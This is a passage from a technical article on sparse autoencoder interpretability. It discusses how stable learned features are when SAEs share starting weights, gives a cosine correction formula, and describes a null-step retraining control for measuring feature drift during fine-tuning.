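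*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that benchmark scores stabilize before the dictionary does. It compares BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction and probing were already close to the reference, but only 2% of latents had a strict match in the reference. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. Shared starting weights would explain this rise poorly, since they should increase matching most when the SAE has moved least from those weights.

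A stability test should therefore give each SAE its own random start, as EleutherAI did in an early comparison that found 53% of latents shared. Where SAEs already share a start, as those in Gemma Scope do, researchers can at least report each direction's cosine with its start, c_A in one SAE and c_B in the other. They can then remove the inherited part:

(cos(a, b) − c_A c_B) / √((1 − c_A²)(1 − c_B²))

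The corrected score is the cosine between the two movements, v·w. If two directions each have a cosine of 0.8 with their common start and a cosine of 0.75 with each other, the corrected score is (0.75 − 0.8²)/(1 − 0.8²) = 0.31. The random-dictionary correction would give 0.73.

Even a high value doesn't show that an SAE with different starting weights would find the same feature. Two SAEs with the same starting weights and similar data receive similar updates, so both may move towards a solution that depends on those weights. Testing for this requires training SAEs from independent starting weights.

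### Retraining on an unchanged model

Researchers sometimes share starting weights between SAEs on purpose. To follow how features change during fine-tuning, they train an SAE at each model checkpoint, starting from the previous checkpoint's SAE, so that latent 17 in one SAE corresponds to latent 17 in the next. The extra training can move a latent's direction even if the model stays the same, so a change in direction can be mistaken for a change in the model.

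*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, a collection of data and code that its creators released anonymously for peer review, contains a control for this:

1. Take the SAE for the original model.
2. Retrain it with exactly the same procedure as at a fine-tuning checkpoint, but on activations from the original, unchanged model.
3. Measure how far its directions move. The model hasn't changed, so all of this drift comes from retraining.
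4. Compare it with the drift between real checkpoints.

The collection covers five fine-tuning runs on grade-school maths problems, with SAEs at four layers. It also includes repeats of the control with different seeds and over seven consecutive retraining steps, since drift may build up. For JumpReLU SAEs at layer 18, the reported share is 95.1%, which seems to mean that retraining alone reproduces that much of the drift between checkpoints. Adjusting for latents that stayed frozen lowers the share to 91.3%.

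On that reading, less than a tenth of the apparent change in features comes from the change in the model. The remainder could still be a real effect. If drift is one minus the cosine, it grows with the square of the distance moved, so an 8.7% share would correspond to moving about 0.3 times as far as retraining moves the features.

The random-dictionary baseline, about 0.13 for these SAEs with 7,168 latents in 896 dimensions, doesn't help here either. We want to measure how far the match falls below 1, so the baseline has to be the match after retraining on an unchanged model.

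These figures come from an anonymous source and cover one design at one layer, so they show that the problem can be severe but not how common it is. The SAE training was repeated with different seeds, but the fine-tuning was not. Another fine-tuning run could change the model more, in which case retraining would account for a smaller share of the drift.
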